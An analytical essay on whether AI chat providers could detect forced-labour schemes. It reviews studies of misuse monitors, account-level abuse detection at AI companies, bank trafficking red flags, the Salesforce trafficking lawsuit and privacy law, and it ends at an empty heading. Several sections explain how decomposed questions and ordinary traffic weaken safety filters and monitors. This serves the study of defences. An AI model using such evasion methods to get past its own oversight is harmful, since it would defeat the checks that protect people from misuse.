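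Some evidence suggests that the gap is large. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) wrote hard questions about biology and computer security that models with strong safety training refuse. GPT-5 answered about 1% of these questions when they asked it directly, but 48% of the harmless-looking smaller questions they derived from them. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet the figures were 3% and 42%, and a refusal benchmark would have recorded only the first figure for each model.

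AIR-Bench hints at the same pattern in office work, where Claude 3 Sonnet mostly accepted the requests that looked most like routine personnel work. It refused more than 90% of requests to make automated decisions about social scoring or profiling, but fewer than 20% when the decision was about employment or housing. However, the model is old, and deciding who gets a job is very different from holding someone in debt bondage.

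Refusal rates on harmful prompts also don't measure how a model treats honest users, so a model that refused everything would score 100%. A request for a lease on a house in New Jersey, which is close to ordinary paperwork, is the printed example in SORRY-Bench's legal advice category. Xie and colleagues tested more than 50 models and found that only Gemini 1.5 Flash consistently refused requests of this type. A developer could train a model to refuse every request for a contract or ledger, but that would block landlords and employers as well as the captor.

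### One harmless-looking request at a time

Brown and colleagues then tested filters on the smaller questions. They derived some from questions that safety-trained models refuse, and the rest from a published set on similar subjects that the same models almost always answer. The filter had to identify which source each question came from. Both groups cover much the same science, so the filter could not succeed by recognising the topic. The studies of job advertisements did not include such a close comparison.

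Llama Guard 3 scored an AUC of 0.60 on the harmless-looking requests, only slightly better than guessing. Brown and colleagues then trained it on a fifth of the data, which raised the score to 0.76. The filter did better on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model break its rules, scoring 0.71 before training and 0.89 after.

The 0.76 probably overstates how well the filter would work in practice, because it was trained on examples produced in the same way as the test. An operator looking for forced labour would first have to find verified ledgers and rosters to train on. It isn't clear that any filter could score much higher on this test, because Brown and colleagues labelled each request by its source, so a request for a plain fact counted as harmful if it came from a harmful question.

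### The rest of the conversation

Pramod and colleagues built about 6,200 synthetic transcripts of AI agents at work and ran 17 monitor set-ups on them. The relevant subset has 582 conversations in which the user's requests add up to something harmful and 583 in which they don't. Two of the set-ups judged the assistant's current action and differed mainly in how much they read.

| What the monitor read | AUC | Harmful conversations flagged, with at most 10% false positives |
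|---|---|---|
| The assistant's current message | 0.904 | 78% |
| Everything up to that message | 0.952 | 94% |

Context helped, but the monitor that read one message at a time already scored 0.904, far above Llama Guard's 0.60. The monitoring model was newer, and the transcripts were easier in one respect because they include the assistant carrying out the harm. A monitor can judge that step without seeing the rest of the transcript, but a conversation about payroll has no such step.

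Pramod and colleagues also measured the timing of flags, crediting a monitor only if its first flag fell between the assistant's first harmful commitment and the completion of the user's goal. The best set-up did this in 50% of harmful conversations, and nearly all of the mistimed flags were too early. The researchers chose the thresholds using the test data, and fixing them in advance lowered the results by about 12 percentage points on average.

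Strict scoring explains part of this. The set-up with the highest AUC, 0.960, placed its first flag correctly in only 17% of cases, largely because it tended to flag the user's message just before the assistant's first harmful act. An operator would be unlikely to object to that, and for a labour scheme an early alarm would be the most valuable kind, since it might come before anyone has travelled. But when Pramod and colleagues inspected a sample of 21 early flags, many fell on preparatory steps that did no direct harm, and one came before anything harmful had appeared. Recruitment consists almost entirely of preparatory steps that are lawful in themselves.

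The monitors also wrongly flagged refusals. Pramod and colleagues copied the harmful conversations and changed them so that the assistant declined at the first harmful step. Most of the monitoring models still flagged between 28% and 48% of these copies, even when instructed to judge the assistant's actions. They were apparently reacting to the topic. A monitor that does this might also flag a captive worker who asks how to get out of a compound.

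All of this took place inside single conversations, so it can't show what a user's earlier chats would add.

### A buffer for each user

The simplest way to give a detector more history is to show it a user's most recent requests. Brown and colleagues tried this with a window of fewer than 100 requests, because the classifier could take in only a limited amount of text. It worked well when about half of the user's requests were harmful, but when harmless requests were much more common, they pushed earlier harmful ones out of the window.

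Their alternative keeps requests by suspicion instead of date:

1. A filter scores every request the user sends.
2. The system stores up to 30 of the highest-scoring requests, however old they are.
3. When a new request arrives, a language model reads the stored ones together, starting with the most suspicious, and labels the user as harmful or harmless.
4. If the label is harmful, the service denies the user's further requests.

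Brown and colleagues tested the buffer on simulated users with histories of 10 to 400 requests. AUC is hard to translate into practical terms, so the last column below estimates how many harmful cases each detector would catch if the operator accepted a false-positive rate of 1%. The estimate assumes that harmful and harmless scores both follow bell curves of equal width, in which case

recall = Φ(√2 × Φ⁻¹(AUC) − 2.33).

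Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, and 1% of the curve lies above 2.33. Brown and colleagues did not publish these recall figures, and the real curves may have other shapes.

| Detector | AUC | Estimated recall at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, untrained, no buffer | 0.60 | 2% |
| Llama Guard 3, trained, no buffer | 0.76 | 9% |
| Llama Guard 3, trained, with buffer | 0.79 | 12% |
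| Llama 3 70B, no buffer | 0.71 | 6% |
| Llama 3 70B, with buffer | 0.86 | 21% |

The detectors with a buffer rank users, while those without one appear to rank single requests, so the comparison isn't exact. The buffer improved both detectors, but both remained far from reliable. At 21% recall and 1% false positives, a flag would be about 21 times as common among harmful users as among harmless ones. The payroll in the worked example had a similar ratio, 20, and on its own it raised the probability of a scheme to about 0.02%.

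In theory, history should have helped much more. If a user sent 30 harmful requests and each gave independent evidence as strong as an AUC of 0.76, averaging their scores would separate harmful from harmless users almost perfectly, with an AUC above 0.999. The trained Llama Guard reached 0.79 with the user's history. Some of the shortfall must come from harmless requests in the history, and some from requests that repeat the same evidence. The rest may arise because the model combines clues poorly, since the larger Llama 3 70B gained five times as much from the buffer. Both models date from 2024, and a current one would probably combine the clues better.

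### How ordinary work dilutes the signal

Brown and colleagues found that a large proportion of harmless requests still drove up false positives for every classifier they tried, even with the buffer. A simple model shows why dilution is so damaging. Suppose a user sends n requests, a fraction f of them harmful, and a harmful request scores on average d standard deviations higher than a harmless one. An analyst averages all the scores. The gap between a harmful user and a harmless one, measured against the random variation in that average, is

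separation = f × d × √n.

An AUC of 0.76 for detecting a single harmful request corresponds to d = 1. With 100 requests per user, the result depends heavily on f.

| Share of requests that are harmful | Separation | AUC for telling users apart |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 5 | above 0.999 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 | 0.76 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.1 | 0.53 |

If the harmful share falls to a tenth of what it was, the analyst needs a hundred times as many requests to get the same separation. The drop affects the buffer less than it affects an average, because the buffer discards low-scoring requests. But a longer harmless history also contains more requests that happen to score high, and those can displace harmful ones from the buffer's 30 places.

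A farm that holds its workers in debt may use a chat assistant mainly for seed orders, invoices and letters to the tax office. These ordinary requests would make any requests related to forced labour harder to detect in the farm's history, even if the farm wasn't trying to hide them.

The formula is also too generous, because it treats all honest users as alike. Honest employers differ from one another. A fish plant on a remote coast will write about passports, housing and wage deductions month after month, and its average score will stay above that of a dental practice however long the analyst watches. Let v be the standard deviation of honest users' long-run averages, on the same scale as d. Then, if harmful users vary in the same way,

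separation = f × d ÷ √(1/n + v²).

A longer history shrinks 1/n but doesn't change v. With f at 1 in 10, d at 1 and v at 0.1 (an invented value), the separation can't exceed 1, so the AUC stays at or below about 0.76 even after years of records. More history averages out the chance variation in single requests, but a captor still resembles an honest employer in the same trade.

### Grouping activity across accounts

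If a scheme's recruiter, site manager and bookkeeper have separate accounts, a buffer for each user will keep their requests apart. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor for misuse spread over several accounts. The work has the same lead researcher as the buffer study and concerns attacks on computer systems. For each new request, the monitor goes through these steps:

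1. **Score.** An ordinary monitor reads the request and its conversation, and gives a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. **Group.** Another model turns the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. The system compares the embedding e with the centre cⱼ of every existing group and finds the group with the largest inner product ⟨e, cⱼ⟩. If that value is high enough, the request joins the group. Otherwise it starts a new one.
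3. **Store.** Each group keeps its most suspicious texts, without duplicates.
4. **Escalate.** If the request itself scores high, or if the highest scores in the group add up to more than a set limit, a language model reads the stored texts from different accounts together. It then allows or refuses the request.

Comparing each request with every earlier conversation would be too slow on a busy service. Grouping the conversations makes the comparison practical because there are far fewer groups than conversations. The last step happens rarely, so about 99% of traffic has almost no extra delay.

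The researchers hid simulated attacks in harmless records of coding agents and web chats. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any of its requests, and they counted false positives by conversation.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ordinary | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Cross-account | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
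| 100 | Ordinary | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Cross-account | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Cross-account | 85.0% | 4.30% |

At 100 to 1, the cross-account monitor caught 85.0% of attacks while disturbing fewer than half as many harmless conversations as the ordinary monitor. Brown and colleagues report that this advantage shrinks but remains when the amount of harmless traffic becomes very large. Both monitors also perform worse in absolute terms, as the rows for 10 and 100 show.

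The ratio of 100 to 1 still strongly favours the monitor. At the worked example's ratio of 100,000 to 1, a false-positive rate of 4.30% would mean about 4,300 mistaken refusals for every harmful conversation.

Counting recall by attack and false positives by conversation also makes the two figures hard to compare, which is a serious problem for office work. A monitor that refused 4.3% of all conversations at random would catch about 20% of schemes that hold five conversations and 89% of those that hold fifty, because each conversation is another chance of a refusal. An honest employer with fifty conversations would have the same 89% chance of at least one refusal. A labour scheme can stay open for years, so high recall counted this way would be almost meaningless unless false positives were also counted by employer.

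The cross-account monitor did better than chance. In a two-month trial, six people who knew exactly how it worked attacked successive versions of it. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up across sessions. Within one conversation, the rate rose at first and then levelled off after a few thousand words. For these attacks, evidence from other sessions helped detection in a way that a longer transcript of the same chat did not. The trial also showed that ambiguous texts could stay in a group's memory for too long and cause false alarms, so the researchers changed how the monitor stores and ranks its evidence.

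### What carries over to payroll and recruitment

None of these three monitoring studies tested forced labour or used payroll records or job advertisements. Their experiments covered only biology and computer security. The closest example is a case that Brown and colleagues cited as motivation in 2025, in which people used language models to write cover letters and prepare interview answers for fraudulent job applications, but those people were deceiving employers rather than workers.

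The general finding should carry over to forced labour, because several weak signs together can be stronger evidence than any one of them, whatever the subject. The size of the gain and the methods may not carry over.

The buffer handles ledgers poorly because it stores requests based on their individual scores. If a captor's payroll scores the same as any other payroll, it will not be among the 30 stored requests unless the user has sent very little else. Higher-scoring requests will fill the buffer instead, perhaps a safety notice about chemical burns or a summary of a news story about a murder. A buffer for labour abuse would need a different rule, such as keeping the latest payroll, fee schedule, document register and set of house rules regardless of score, but nobody in these studies tried this.

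Grouping by meaning has almost the reverse problem. A scheme's advertisement, shift roster and debt ledger have little in common, so they would fall into three groups. The ledger would join thousands of legitimate ledgers, and the highest scores in that group could add up to an alarm just because the group is so large. An embedding mostly captures what a text is about, so it would probably place a ledger on which debts shrink next to one on which they grow, even though that difference is what matters to an investigator. Simple arithmetic on the balances would distinguish the two better.

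Grouping is better suited to recruitment text. It can find recurring company names, like those in OpenAI's "Wrong Number" case, and it would also group identical advertisements from several accounts. However, recruitment agencies often repeat their own advertisements, as they did on the Lithuanian job site.

| Material | Buffer for one user | Grouping across accounts |
|---|---|---|
| The same job advertised from several accounts | Little help if each text scores low | Probably useful, but it will find honest agencies as well |
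| A contract or house rule with abusive terms | Useful if the filter recognises the terms | Useful if several sites share the text |
| Payroll on which debts keep growing | Likely to be missed | Likely to disappear among honest payrolls |
| Travel bookings and visa letters | Likely to be missed | Useful only if names or routes recur |

These predictions are based on how the methods work, not on measurements. A result from Pramod and colleagues is a reason to be cautious about assuming that a detector that works on one threat will work on another. Their set-up with the AUC of 0.960 judged the combined purpose of the user's requests. On prompt injection, where a stranger hides an instruction in an email or web page and the agent obeys it, its AUC fell to 0.521, close to chance, because the user in those cases has done nothing wrong. A bookkeeper who believes she is administering staff loans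 has no bad intentions either. Set-ups that judged the assistant's actions worked on both threats, but the action in her case is adding up a column of figures, which looks harmless.

The false-positive rates are the results that apply least to forced labour. The harmless traffic in the 2026 study came from programmers and people browsing the web, who seldom write anything resembling a cyberattack. For forced labour, it would come from honest employers who house migrant workers, recover their travel costs and keep copies of their passports. A monitor that disturbs 4.30% of ordinary conversations could disturb a much larger share of theirs. Stronger models won't necessarily fix this. The study's monitor ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from April 2025. A current model might weigh the evidence better, but it still couldn't tell from a payroll whether workers are locked in.

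An AI company could measure the effect without publishing anyone's conversations. It would need the histories of accounts it has already linked to labour abuse, such as the Poipet accounts, and those of verified employers in the same trades. It could then run the same monitor on single requests, whole conversations, whole accounts and groups of accounts, and count how many honest employers it would have wrongly flagged each time.

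## Account monitoring in practice at AI companies and banks

AI companies already close accounts because of what users have done over weeks or months. In their documents, the companies describe parts of this work but seldom report how often it goes wrong. Banks have watched customers for signs of trafficking for longer, under laws that specify what to do when they suspect it.

### From a signal to a ban

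Microsoft's description is the most orderly. It covers Azure OpenAI, the cloud service through which businesses build OpenAI's models into their own software. According to Microsoft, the process starts with a filter and ends with a person:

1. A classifier checks prompts and answers for set categories of harm and assigns severity levels.
2. Algorithms look for patterns in the customer's use, such as how often harmful content turns up and how severe it is.
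3. Authorised employees may read what the system has flagged, and either confirm or correct its verdict.

Customers receive a notice of suspected abuse and, Microsoft warns, should be ready to respond if they want to avoid an interruption of service.

The second step seems mostly to add up the results of the first, so it may not be the account-level monitoring that forced labour calls for. If it works this way, it would miss a captor's payrolls for much the same reason as the buffer of suspicious requests, because ten thousand texts with a severity of 0 still add up to 0. Microsoft gives frequency and severity only as examples, so its algorithms may use other signs too.

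Under the June 2024 wording of Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for Azure OpenAI Service*, reviewers can open a prompt or an answer only if the system has flagged it. They retrieve each one by its request number, from a secured workstation and with a manager's approval. These rules sensibly protect customers' secrets, but a reviewer who receives a flagged clause about passports doesn't receive the fee schedule and the ledger that passed without a flag.

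OpenAI's published cases begin with an investigation. In the Poipet case, after the lead from WhatsApp, OpenAI banned the network, gave "relevant indicators" to industry partners and authorities, and took steps to make it harder for the users to return. These indicators are probably traces such as email addresses and phone numbers, rather than signs of forced labour like those the ILO lists.

OpenAI's October 2025 report gives a better idea of how investigators connect accounts. It describes a group of Korean-language accounts, many of them active in the same narrow windows of time. Each account seemed to stick to one job, such as converting browser extensions or setting up a private network. In another case, somebody had registered a ChatGPT account with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages. A forced labour scheme might leave similar traces if its recruiter, site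 manager and bookkeeper each had an account. The staff of any honest office would leave them too, and suspicion in the Korean case rested partly on the activity's resemblance to phishing attacks on diplomatic missions that a security company had reported.

In August 2025 Anthropic described a method that summarises individual conversations, then examines the summaries together to find misuse that is only visible across many of them. Anthropic was using the method to monitor models that operate computers and to look for possible hacking. It could respond to misuse with measures ranging from a warning to closing the account. Google's policy for developers who use its Gemini models describes automated flagging, employee review of projects that are flagged repeatedly, and responses ranging from contacting the developer to closing the account.

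Of these methods, Anthropic's comes closest to what detecting a labour scheme would require. A summary could record that no worker's debt ever falls, even if no filter had flagged the payroll. That depends on what Anthropic instructs the summarising model to look for, since a model instructed to look for hacking is unlikely to mention wages.

Microsoft's procedure and OpenAI's account of a single case, in Poipet, are different kinds of document, so the table's comparison is limited. OpenAI may well take steps that it left out of its account.

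| Step | Azure procedure | Poipet case |
|---|---|---|
| Automated scoring | Categories, severity and frequency | Not described |
| Grouping related accounts | Patterns within one customer's traffic | A "coordinated network", with no explanation of how OpenAI linked it |
| Human review | Employees read flagged items | Investigators worked on the case, but OpenAI doesn't explain how they judged each user |
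| Warning | Notice to the customer | None mentioned |
| Ban | Possible interruption of service | All accounts associated with the operation |
| Sharing with other firms | Not among the steps | Yes, with partners it doesn't name |
| Referral to police | Not among the steps | "Relevant authorities", which it doesn't name |

The last row matters most for a captive worker. OpenAI doesn't say which country's authorities it contacted or what they did, so outsiders can't tell whether the information reached anyone able to free people in Poipet.

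### Sharing between companies, and life after a ban

Bans often fail to end an operation. Scam centres very often try to start again while changing some of their habits, according to OpenAI's October report. A Russian influence operation called "Stop News", which OpenAI had exposed in October 2024, was back within a year, making fewer images and more video scripts. Its operators also asked ChatGPT for prompts, apparently for another company's video model. When WhatsApp banned a Cambodian scam centre's fake investment groups, the scammers generated messages blaming the bans on a competitor's false reports.

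Companies can make it harder for banned users to return by telling each other what they find. OpenAI and Meta have each shared information that helped further investigations. OpenAI used a report from Anthropic to work out that the same people were behind an influence operation Anthropic had exposed and one OpenAI had disrupted the year before.

These exchanges should work best with details that recur exactly, such as a phone number or the name of a fake company. A debt ledger gives another company little to search for beyond the employer's name and perhaps the workers' names. If the first company wrongly flags an honest recruitment agency, the agency could lose access to several services.

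### Business customers and intermediaries

Some business customers can remove much of their traffic from Azure's monitoring. Microsoft lets eligible customers apply for "modified abuse monitoring" if they handle highly confidential data, or conclude that they have no right to let Microsoft store and review their prompts. Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for Azure OpenAI Service* calls these eligible customers managed customers. Once Microsoft approves an application, the service stores no prompts or answers for that subscription, according to Microsoft Q&A (2025), the company's public help forum. Microsoft acknowledges that detection may be less accurate without human review.

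A company that runs payroll or processes visas for other employers would have a strong case for this exemption because it handles wage, passport and immigration records, which are the most likely to show signs of forced labour. The company could still monitor its own clients, whom it knows far better than Microsoft does, but Microsoft would have no stored history to examine.

Even with full monitoring, a provider may be able to identify only the intermediary. Azure's abuse monitoring works at the level of the "resource", one customer's installation of the service. Microsoft has described a separate feature that ranks end users by a weighted abuse score, but it requires the customer to send user identifiers with its requests.

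An invented example shows how much that identifier matters. A payroll company has 2,000 employers as clients. Each sends 50 requests a month, and one runs a forced labour scheme. The filter flags 1% of honest requests and every request from the scheme, though a real filter would be unlikely to catch them all.

| What the provider can count | Without the scheme | With the scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Flags across all 100,000 requests | about 1,000 | about 1,050 |
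| Flags for that one employer's 50 requests | about one every two months | 50 in one month |

Chance alone would typically move the total by about 30 in either direction, so an extra 50 would attract little attention. Identifiers would make the scheme obvious. The example favours the filter, since ordinary ledgers wouldn't trigger it. Vendors of the chat software used in scam compounds could present the same difficulty.

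### How banks look for trafficking

A bank's monitoring software compares transactions with a set of rules and raises an alert when one doesn't fit them. An analyst checks the alert against what the bank knows about the customer. If the activity still looks suspicious, the bank files a suspicious activity report, a form that includes a box for human trafficking. The report goes to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the part of the US Treasury that collects these reports for investigators.

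FinCEN supplies the warning signs, which it calls red flags. It worked with police, charities and banks to draw up its first list for trafficking, and agreed common terms for the reports so that investigators could find them (FinCEN, 2014). The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, published trafficking indicators in 2018. FinCEN's 2020 supplement covered four newer tactics, including front companies and exploitative employment. According to the law firm note on JD Supra, the update was needed because traffickers had changed their methods.

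FinCEN (2026) published the latest list of signs in May, before the football World Cup, using banks' reports, public sources and information from police. Most of the signs concern sex trafficking. One is three payments in quick succession to different accounts, which may be the door fee, service fee and tip at an illicit massage business. The table lists the signs most relevant to forced labour, with innocent explanations added.

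| Red flag | What it may mean | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A business has no payroll, or far less than similar firms | It doesn't pay its workers | A family runs it, or pays staff from another bank |
| A customer spends almost nothing on essentials, and any paycheck goes straight to one person or firm | Somebody else controls the worker's money | The employer provides room and board, and the worker sends wages home |
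| An account pays for many rooms and buys food or toiletries in bulk | Somebody is housing a captive group | A building firm is lodging its crew |

The payroll sign is much better than a count of harmful words, because it compares a business with others in its trade. A bank could calculate

z = (r − m) ÷ σ,

where r is the share of takings that the business spends on wages, m is the average for similar firms and σ is the standard deviation. Suppose, with invented figures, that restaurants spend 30% on average, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. A restaurant that spends 4% has a z of −3.25. If the shares followed a bell curve, only about one honest restaurant in 1,700 would fall so low. They probably don't follow one, because family restaurants that pay no formal wages would form a cluster of their own near zero.

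Banks also have better evidence of what happened. A manager can tell a chat assistant that wages go out every Friday, but the bank's records show whether they do. If an employer deducts a worker's debt before payday, however, the bank may see only a small wage payment, while the deduction that explains it is recorded in the ledger the chat assistant helped to write. Neither the bank nor the AI company has any record of whether the worker is free to leave.

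The second red flag raises the same problem as the fish plant in the worked example. A migrant who eats and sleeps at the plant and sends each paycheck to her husband fits nearly all of the flag's wording. FinCEN says that no single red flag is conclusive and tells banks to consider the customer's history, normal practice in the trade and whether several signs appear together. This advice is sound as long as the analyst remembers that living on site can produce several signs at once.

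### Alerts, reports and closed accounts

A 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large American banks, gives a rough idea of how much work this monitoring creates. In 2017, 19 institutions reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed more than 640,000 suspicious activity reports. Those that kept track of police inquiries received follow-up on a median of about 4% of their reports. For every 1,000 alerts, then,

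1,000 × 0.04 = 40 reports, and 40 × 0.04 = 1.6 follow-ups.

The second multiplication is only approximate, since the 4% comes from a subset of the banks. The figures also cover every kind of suspected crime, and the survey's sponsor wanted lighter rules. A report that led to no follow-up was not necessarily wrong, since police may already have had the information or had no time to use it. Still, 24 of every 25 alerts ended without a report, even though these banks knew who their customers were and had decades of records for tuning their rules.

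The May 2026 notice doesn't give the number of trafficking reports banks file or the number of investigations that follow. A bank can therefore apply the list without knowing which signs have helped identify victims and which mostly flag migrants. Chat services that copied the method would also lack this information, and they would have no comparable history of reports to learn it from.

A suspicious account may belong to a trafficking victim. According to Slim, traffickers may open fraudulent accounts or lines of credit in their victims' names. FinCEN likewise warns that a phone number from a sex advertisement could lead to a victim's account or a trafficker's. When a bank closes such an account, the survivor can be left with a bad record that prevents them from receiving wages from an honest job. To address this problem, a programme based at the United Nations University began working with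 banks in 2019 to open basic accounts for survivors. The programme is evidence that survivors are excluded from banking, but it doesn't show how often monitoring for trafficking is the cause.

### Where the comparison with banks breaks down

American banks must collect a customer's identifying details before opening an account and verify them then or within a reasonable time afterwards. A bank that suspects a restaurant can check its registered owner, trade and usual takings. A chat service may have only an email address and the user's own description of the business, so it has much less to check the user against. Duncan Okindo and many of the workers around him used the free version of ChatGPT. OpenAI could say only that the Poipet accounts "very likely" came from Cambodia.

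Banks also have a legal duty to report suspicious activity, with a penalty if they fail and protection from lawsuits if they report in good faith. This encourages them to report when in doubt, which probably explains some of the reports that nobody follows up. Chat services have no equivalent general duty in American law to report a suspicious debt ledger, so they choose what to look for and whom to tell.

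Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act also protects financial institutions from liability when they tell each other about customers they suspect of laundering money from trafficking. FinCEN strongly encourages them to use this provision, and to share information across borders where appropriate. The protection doesn't cover OpenAI and Meta when they exchange leads about scammers.

The two systems also differ in whether they alert the suspect. FinCEN tells bank staff not to confront a customer they suspect is a trafficker or a victim, and to contact the police immediately. Azure's procedure includes a notice to the customer. This makes sense when an employee or an outside user has misused a respectable company's account, because the company can stop the misuse. But if the customer runs the labour scheme, the notice warns them to move to another provider.

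### G.G. v. Salesforce

A lawsuit against Salesforce tests whether a supplier of ordinary business software can be liable for what it should have noticed about a customer. Salesforce sells software that companies use to keep track of their customers, and one of its clients was Backpage, a classified advertising website. In 2016 a trafficker used Backpage to sell a thirteen-year-old runaway, known in court as G.G., for sex. She and her mother sued Salesforce under section 1595 of the federal trafficking law, which lets victims claim damages from anyone who knowingly benefits from taking part in a venture that they "knew or should have known" had committed a trafficking offence.

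A trial judge dismissed the claim in 2022. The Seventh Circuit, a federal court of appeals, reversed that decision in August 2023. The panel was divided, as the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports. Judge David Hamilton (2023), in *G.G. and Deanna Rose v. Salesforce.com, Inc*, set out the majority's view of what a victim has to show:

1. A venture committed a trafficking offence. The venture can be a general business, and here it was Backpage itself.
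2. The supplier knew, or should have known, that the venture had done so. It need not have known about the particular victim.
3. The supplier took part in the venture. Long and active support for the business can be enough, without any direct part in the trafficking.
4. The supplier knew that it was benefiting. Ordinary payment for its services will do.

"Should have known" is a negligence standard, so a company can meet it without intending to help. The court used two sources to infer that Salesforce should have known, and did not need any single document in Salesforce's software to reveal the crime. Newspapers and state officials had been calling Backpage a centre of sex trafficking for years before Salesforce signed its first contract in 2013. Salesforce staff had also allegedly consulted Backpage repeatedly about its needs and its growth.

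In the majority opinion, Hamilton assumed that selling standard software, like selling furniture or delivering pizza, doesn't make a supplier a participant. General awareness of a problem isn't enough either. He cited with approval an earlier ruling that a hotel company's knowing that trafficking happened in cheap hotels generally didn't show that it should have known about a specific operation.

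None of this established what Salesforce had done, because Salesforce had asked the court to dismiss the case based on the complaint alone. The court therefore had to treat the allegations as true, and Hamilton wrote that the judges did not vouch for them.

Salesforce then demanded that the plaintiffs remove several allegations that it said they had no evidence for, and their amended complaint no longer claimed that Salesforce had built custom software for Backpage. In January 2026, the Northern District of Illinois still let the section 1595 claim continue (*G.G. (a minor), et al. v. Salesforce.com, Inc*, 2026). The plaintiffs alleged that Salesforce earned more than $1.4 million from Backpage, spent several days helping it filter past customers for marketing messages, and helped it copy its data to the Netherlands. The judge agreed that answering occasional technical questions wouldn't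 count as participation, but found that the alleged support went far beyond that.

She also wrote that nothing in the appeal ruling implied that the outcome depended on the custom software. That reading is debatable, since Hamilton listed software "designed specifically for Backpage" among his reasons. A second claim failed because it required Salesforce itself to have committed a trafficking crime, which the plaintiffs had not alleged.

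| Question | What the courts have decided | What nobody has yet proved |
|---|---|---|
| Did Salesforce know enough? | The allegations, if true, are enough for "should have known" | What its staff knew, and what they saw when they opened Backpage's data |
| Did it take part? | Years of tailored support can count | How far the support went beyond routine help |
| Did it benefit? | Knowing that it was being paid is enough | Whether it earned the sum alleged, though it left this element unchallenged in the motion decided in January 2026 |

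The answers may take years. In March 2026 the Northern District of Illinois suspended seven consolidated cases against Salesforce, at the company's request, because federal law halts such suits while a related prosecution is pending. In that prosecution, a jury convicted Michael Lacey, a founder of Backpage, on one count of money laundering and acquitted him on another, but couldn't agree on the remaining 84. The government intends to retry him on those after his appeal. In Texas, a judge let another suit go ahead in March 2025 (Kang, 2025, *Salesforce Can't Escape Backpage Sex-Trafficking Suit*), but courts there suspended several of the parallel cases that October. In June 2026 the newest coverage listed on Law360's *G (a minor) et al v. Salesforce, Inc* was still about the Illinois suspension.

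The case bears on forced labour because section 1595 also covers that crime. A worker whose captor kept the debt ledger with an AI company's help could try to bring a similar claim. An ordinary chat subscription looks like the standard software that Hamilton excluded. A chat assistant tailors each answer to the user's request, but it does so for everyone, and no employee has taken an interest in the customer's growth. An AI company whose engineers spent months adapting a model for a labour contractor would be closer to Salesforce's position, particularly if newspapers had already reported on the contractor's camps. Neither ruling dealt with AI, so applying them to AI companies is conjecture.

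Goldman (2026), in *Salesforce Still Can't Avoid Tertiary Liability FOSTA Claims*, objects that many vendors could now face claims for standard services. They would have to judge whether a customer's business is legal, with little information and sometimes before any court has ruled. He points out that at the time of Salesforce's contracts with Backpage, courts had consistently found Backpage not liable for its users' advertisements. He also places Salesforce three steps away from the victim, behind the trafficker and the website. Hamilton answered the point about distance by saying that Backpage was itself one of G.G.'s traffickers, and that Salesforce was therefore a direct partner of one.

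Goldman's worry about information is harder to answer, and monitoring could make it worse for an AI company. A flag that an analyst reads and dismisses could later serve as evidence that the company should have known, even if thousands of honest employers had triggered the same flag. Collecting less information wouldn't necessarily protect the company, because Hamilton refused to read the law in a way that would let a supplier deliberately ignore warning signs, and much of the alleged warning about Backpage was in the newspapers.

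## The privacy costs of monitoring accounts

Account monitoring works by combining records, so it also intrudes on people who have done nothing wrong. Suppose a fruit picker asks a chat assistant to translate a clinic's letter in March, to draft a request for more time on a loan in May and to explain a visa refusal in June. Each request reveals one fact, and he could be asking for a friend. Anyone who reads all three will probably conclude that he is ill, in debt and at risk of deportation. An analyst looking for forced labour can't skip these requests, because debt and irregular migration status can both be signs of it.

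People also tell chat assistants things they don't tell anyone else. Vesti.bg's *Жена мислела, че разговорите ѝ с AI чатбот са лични* reports a survey of 2,000 American adults by DuckDuckGo, a search company that markets itself on privacy and so has an interest in the result. Of those who used AI, 32% had told it something they kept from people they trusted. Only 25% of respondents knew that the government can subpoena chats.

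### The mosaic argument

American lawyers call this reasoning the mosaic theory. Lawfare describes it as the idea that data gathered over time can give a much more detailed and invasive picture than any single item. It came to prominence in *United States v. Jones* (2012), in which police had tracked a suspect's car with a GPS device for 28 days. Justice Scalia's majority opinion relied on the physical trespass of attaching the device. In separate concurrences, Justices Alito and Sotomayor were more concerned about the length of the tracking. Any passer-by can see a car make one trip, but hardly anyone would record every trip for a month.

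Six years later, the reasoning helped decide the U.S. Supreme Court case *Carpenter v. U.S.* (2018). Investigators had obtained a suspect's phone location records from his network without a warrant, which the Court treated as a search under the Fourth Amendment. The Court said that 127 days of such data form an "all-encompassing record" of the owner's whereabouts (quoted by JD Supra), and that the record reveals family, political, professional, religious and sexual associations (extract published by the National Constitution Center).

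The government had relied on the third-party doctrine, under which people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they hand to a business. Earlier cases had applied it to dialled telephone numbers and bank records, but the Supreme Court declined to extend it to phone location records, which it called "detailed, encyclopedic, and effortlessly compiled". Chat histories seem at least as revealing, since a chat may include a diagnosis where a location record may show only a visit to a clinic. A court could still distinguish the two, because a phone reveals its location automatically while a chat user chooses what to type.

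The mosaic argument applies only to government searches. In *Chatrie v. United States*, the U.S. Supreme Court repeated that the Fourth Amendment guards against arbitrary invasions by "governmental officials". An AI company doesn't need a warrant to combine its customers' chats, although contracts and privacy statutes may restrict it. If a law required AI companies to search chats for signs of forced labour, users could argue that the companies were acting for the government and that the constitutional limits applied.

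Governments can also request data that a company has stored. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 794 government requests for user data in the first half of 2026, 146 of them for content. In the previous six months, OpenAI received 309 requests, 75 of them for content, and disclosed data in response to 62 of those 75. These numbers are very small compared with ChatGPT's user base. But if a company has already sorted someone's chats into debts, visas and health, they are much more useful to whoever obtains them than unsorted chats would be.

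### Why most flags would be wrong

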